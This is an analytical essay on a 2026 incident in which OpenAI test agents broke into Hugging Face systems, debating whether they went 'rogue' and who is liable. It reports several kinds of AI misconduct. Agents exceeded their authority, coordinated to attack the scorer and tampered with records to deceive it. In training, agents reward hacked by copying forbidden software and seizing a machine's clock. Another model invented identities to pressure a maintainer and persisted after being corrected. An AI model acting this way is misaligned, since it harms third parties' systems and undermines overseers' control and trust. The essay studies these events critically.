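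Buckley's comparison doesn't fit this evidence. A dog that runs to the park doesn't know that the park is out of bounds, but these agents recognised that they were not allowed to proceed and did so anyway because other agents were doing it.

Some agents had a partial excuse, because they received requests and assignments from other agents on the board and may have treated these as instructions. OpenAI thinks that training its models to work together through an official tool also encouraged them to cooperate through improvised channels. But the excuse applies more to the agents that followed others than to those that started and organised the attack.

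A better version of Woodward's defence would be that the agents did what their training had rewarded. OpenAI found several examples when it reviewed its training records. One agent had to recreate software without seeing the original, but it got access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. Another had to make a social media post show a particular time, although its interface had no way of setting one. It took control of the machine to change the time and was also rewarded. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model.

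This helps explain the agents' behaviour, but it doesn't mean anybody told them to behave that way. A bank that pays staff by the number of accounts they open may encourage them to open fake ones, but it hasn't instructed them to commit fraud. The bank is partly to blame, but the staff have still broken its rules.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, made a more careful claim in Nolan's article. He said the system followed its goal in an unexpected way but "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal". He contrasted this with a model that pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another, and he saw no sign of scheming or of an attempt to mislead users. He spoke in July, before METR published its findings.

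Those findings complicate both parts of his claim. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer. One agreed to end its run early, with a very large budget left, after other agents urged it to sacrifice itself. OpenAI says that messages from other agents caused models to "deviate from their goal". But many of these agents had concluded that they could no longer succeed at their own tasks, and they were helping others pass the same test. They departed from their individual goals, but this is far from pursuing an agenda unrelated to the test.

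The agents also tried hard to deceive, though their targets were mostly software. At least 20 percent showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions to fool the scorer, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small tests in which an agent had faked part of the record. METR found little reasoning about evading people. The clearest examples were misleading descriptions that agents attached to harmful material they submitted to Hugging Face. Ó hÉigeartaigh's statement that there was no scheming is therefore fairly accurate if scheming means a secret plan against the model's overseers, but not if it includes deceiving an automated grader.

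### Two meanings of "rogue"

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, said in the Scientific American article that "rogue" fits the incident if it means behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that a model developed malicious goals of its own. He added that breaking into somebody else's systems was clearly not an acceptable way to pass the test. The evidence METR later published about what the agents recognised supports him.

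His first meaning needs to be more precise, however. OpenAI didn't intend the CoastRunners boat to circle in a lagoon either, so the boat would be rogue if unintended behaviour were enough. The word "far" excludes it only if everyone agrees on how far is far enough. A clearer test is whether the system did something it had no permission to do. The agents did, because they entered computers that belonged to somebody else, while the boat only made useless moves in a game it was supposed to play.

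In the same article by Nolan, Bengio also said that as models become more autonomous and better at strategy, they "often explicitly circumvent or break the rules given to them by users". He called reward hacking one symptom of this trend. On this view, it matters little where a goal came from. That fits his earlier definition, which counts a system as autonomous if it forms subgoals of a task that people gave it. The agents easily meet that part of the definition, because nobody at OpenAI asked them to break into Hugging Face.

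### The paperclip comparison

In *Going rogue*, the mathematician Olle Häggström attacked Buckley's argument with a well-known thought experiment. A very capable AI is told to make as many paperclips as possible, and it destroys everything people care about to make more. This AI never replaces its assigned goal with one of its own. If that means a system hasn't gone rogue, then the paperclip maximiser hasn't either, and "not rogue" can no longer mean there is nothing to worry about.

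Scott Alexander made the same comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. He granted that the AI was in some sense only doing what it was told, but wrote that "that's how misalignment was always going to work".

This is a good argument against feeling reassured. It is less effective against Buckley, who said that security professionals should take the models' abilities seriously and objected mainly to talk of motives. It works better against Newport, who concluded that most people had little to worry about and gave the absence of malicious intent as one reason.

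The comparison with the paperclip maximiser doesn't show that the Hugging Face agents were rogue. Both pursued assigned goals by means that nobody wanted, but the paperclip maximiser is frightening because nobody can stop it and it has the power to destroy the world. The fact that people gave the agents their goal doesn't show that the agents had these features, since even a calculator arguably pursues a goal that people gave it.

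The comparison does show that the source of a goal is a poor test for whether an AI has gone rogue. Someone could consistently keep the test and call the paperclip maximiser deadly but not rogue. But the word "rogue" would then be useless as a warning, because it would leave out the most famous example of the danger.

Neither the broad nor the strict sense of rogue AI depends on where a goal came from. The agents fit the broad sense well, since they pursued a goal in a way that plainly harmed Hugging Face's interests. They were also autonomous, as the strict sense requires, but it is harder to say whether they were outside human control and could have done catastrophic harm.

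For several days, nobody at OpenAI directed or corrected the agents, because nobody knew what they were doing. But OpenAI never lost the ability to stop them. Once it understood what had happened, it ended the tests, and by late July it had shut down the research model and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Alexander mentions Samuel Hammond's stricter definition, which reserves "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The agents used outside computers, but OpenAI could still locate and stop the models behind them.

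As for catastrophe, the agents compromised a company with capable engineers, which suggests they could have done more harm elsewhere. But the known damage was limited, and METR did not investigate whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse. The evidence therefore supports calling the event a serious but temporary loss of control over autonomous agents, though it doesn't establish that they were rogue in the strict sense.

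### The boat and the agents compared

OpenAI's report groups the intrusion with the boat case, describing reward hacking as a long-standing problem and linking to Clark and Amodei's 2016 post as an early example. The answers to the four questions about proxy gaming, authority, objections and concealment show how much the two cases differ.

| Question | CoastRunners boat | Hugging Face agents |
|---|---|---|
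| Proxy gamed, and whose goal missed? | Yes, OpenAI's | Attempted; OpenAI's, with harm to Hugging Face |
| Exceeded authority? | No | Yes |
| Represented an objection? | No sign of it | Yes, in many transcripts |
| Hid or resisted? | No sign of it | Hid from software, rarely from people; no reported resistance to shutdown |

As the first row shows, the boat earned a very high score and so gamed its proxy successfully, but the agents may not have. A large share of them stopped suddenly early on 12 July, probably because of something outside the runs, and METR doesn't know whether their plans would have worked. The usual definition of proxy gaming requires a good score, so the boat is a clearer case of it than the intrusion, though the intrusion is a much clearer case of rogue behaviour.

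Both cases had a bad measure, so the difference comes from what the agents could do and what information they had. They could write plans, find flaws in unfamiliar software and act on other people's computers, and their reasoning shows that many of them recognised they had no permission.

OpenAI's later experiments also suggest that the measure was only part of the cause. When it tested models on ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions from its products, their tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, even though the impossible tasks remained. These results are preliminary and come from the company whose models caused the intrusion, but if they hold up, ordinary restraints can prevent most of this behaviour even while the incentive to cheat remains.

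Anselm Küsters reaches a similar conclusion in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the Centre for European Policy, a think tank. He first saw the case as textbook reward hacking, and he still thinks that term describes the models' motive. But he thinks it doesn't describe what the motive led to, a coordinated effort that reappeared after OpenAI had removed the first message board.

The last row of the table needs some caution because the agents that stopped on 12 July apparently had no warning, so their stopping doesn't show that they would have obeyed an order to stop. A later disclosure is more worrying. According to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic reported on 23 October that its model Mythos 5 had invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. AISI had been testing the model on a task in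 a simulated network. Anthropic found in its review that the model was very difficult to turn away from the attack, even when the company told it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people.

Mythos 5 was also pursuing an assigned task. If Anthropic's account is right, a system can keep its assigned goal and still deceive a person and persist after being corrected. Those behaviors are most of what people fear from a rogue AI, apart from the power to cause a catastrophe.

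### Who has to answer for it

Politicians have adopted the disputed word "rogue". On 30 September 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. At the hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause.

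The lawsuits are also against the company. The day before the hearing, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking a court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit. At an October panel in Washington on who is liable when agents act on their own, Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said that lawyers "aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company", as Keith (2026) reported in *Panel*.

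California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. His complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 such incidents public. These allegations are untested, and the incidents were not necessarily successful attacks. *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that the complaint also calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says the suit singles it out for a problem that all the large developers share, according to Inc. Russia.

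If the hack was foreseeable, Buckley and Salvaggio were right to blame the people who ran the test. But the agents could still have acted beyond their authority, so a court can hold OpenAI responsible without deciding whether its agents went rogue.

In the European Union, the duty to report an incident may depend on whether the model is on the market. Küsters points out that the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already on the market. He concludes that the intrusion probably falls outside the reporting rules, because it came from an internal test of an unreleased model.

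That may be too simple, since about 5 percent of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, and one of them ran code on a Hugging Face worker. Regulators might argue that the duty covers a marketed model even during internal testing with safeguards removed, but Küsters doesn't discuss this. If his reading is right, two identical intrusions could carry different duties because only one of the models was on sale. He suggests that the European Commission clarify the rules or create a separate way to report incidents in testing. In aviation, independent accident investigators already cover test flights as well as certified operations.
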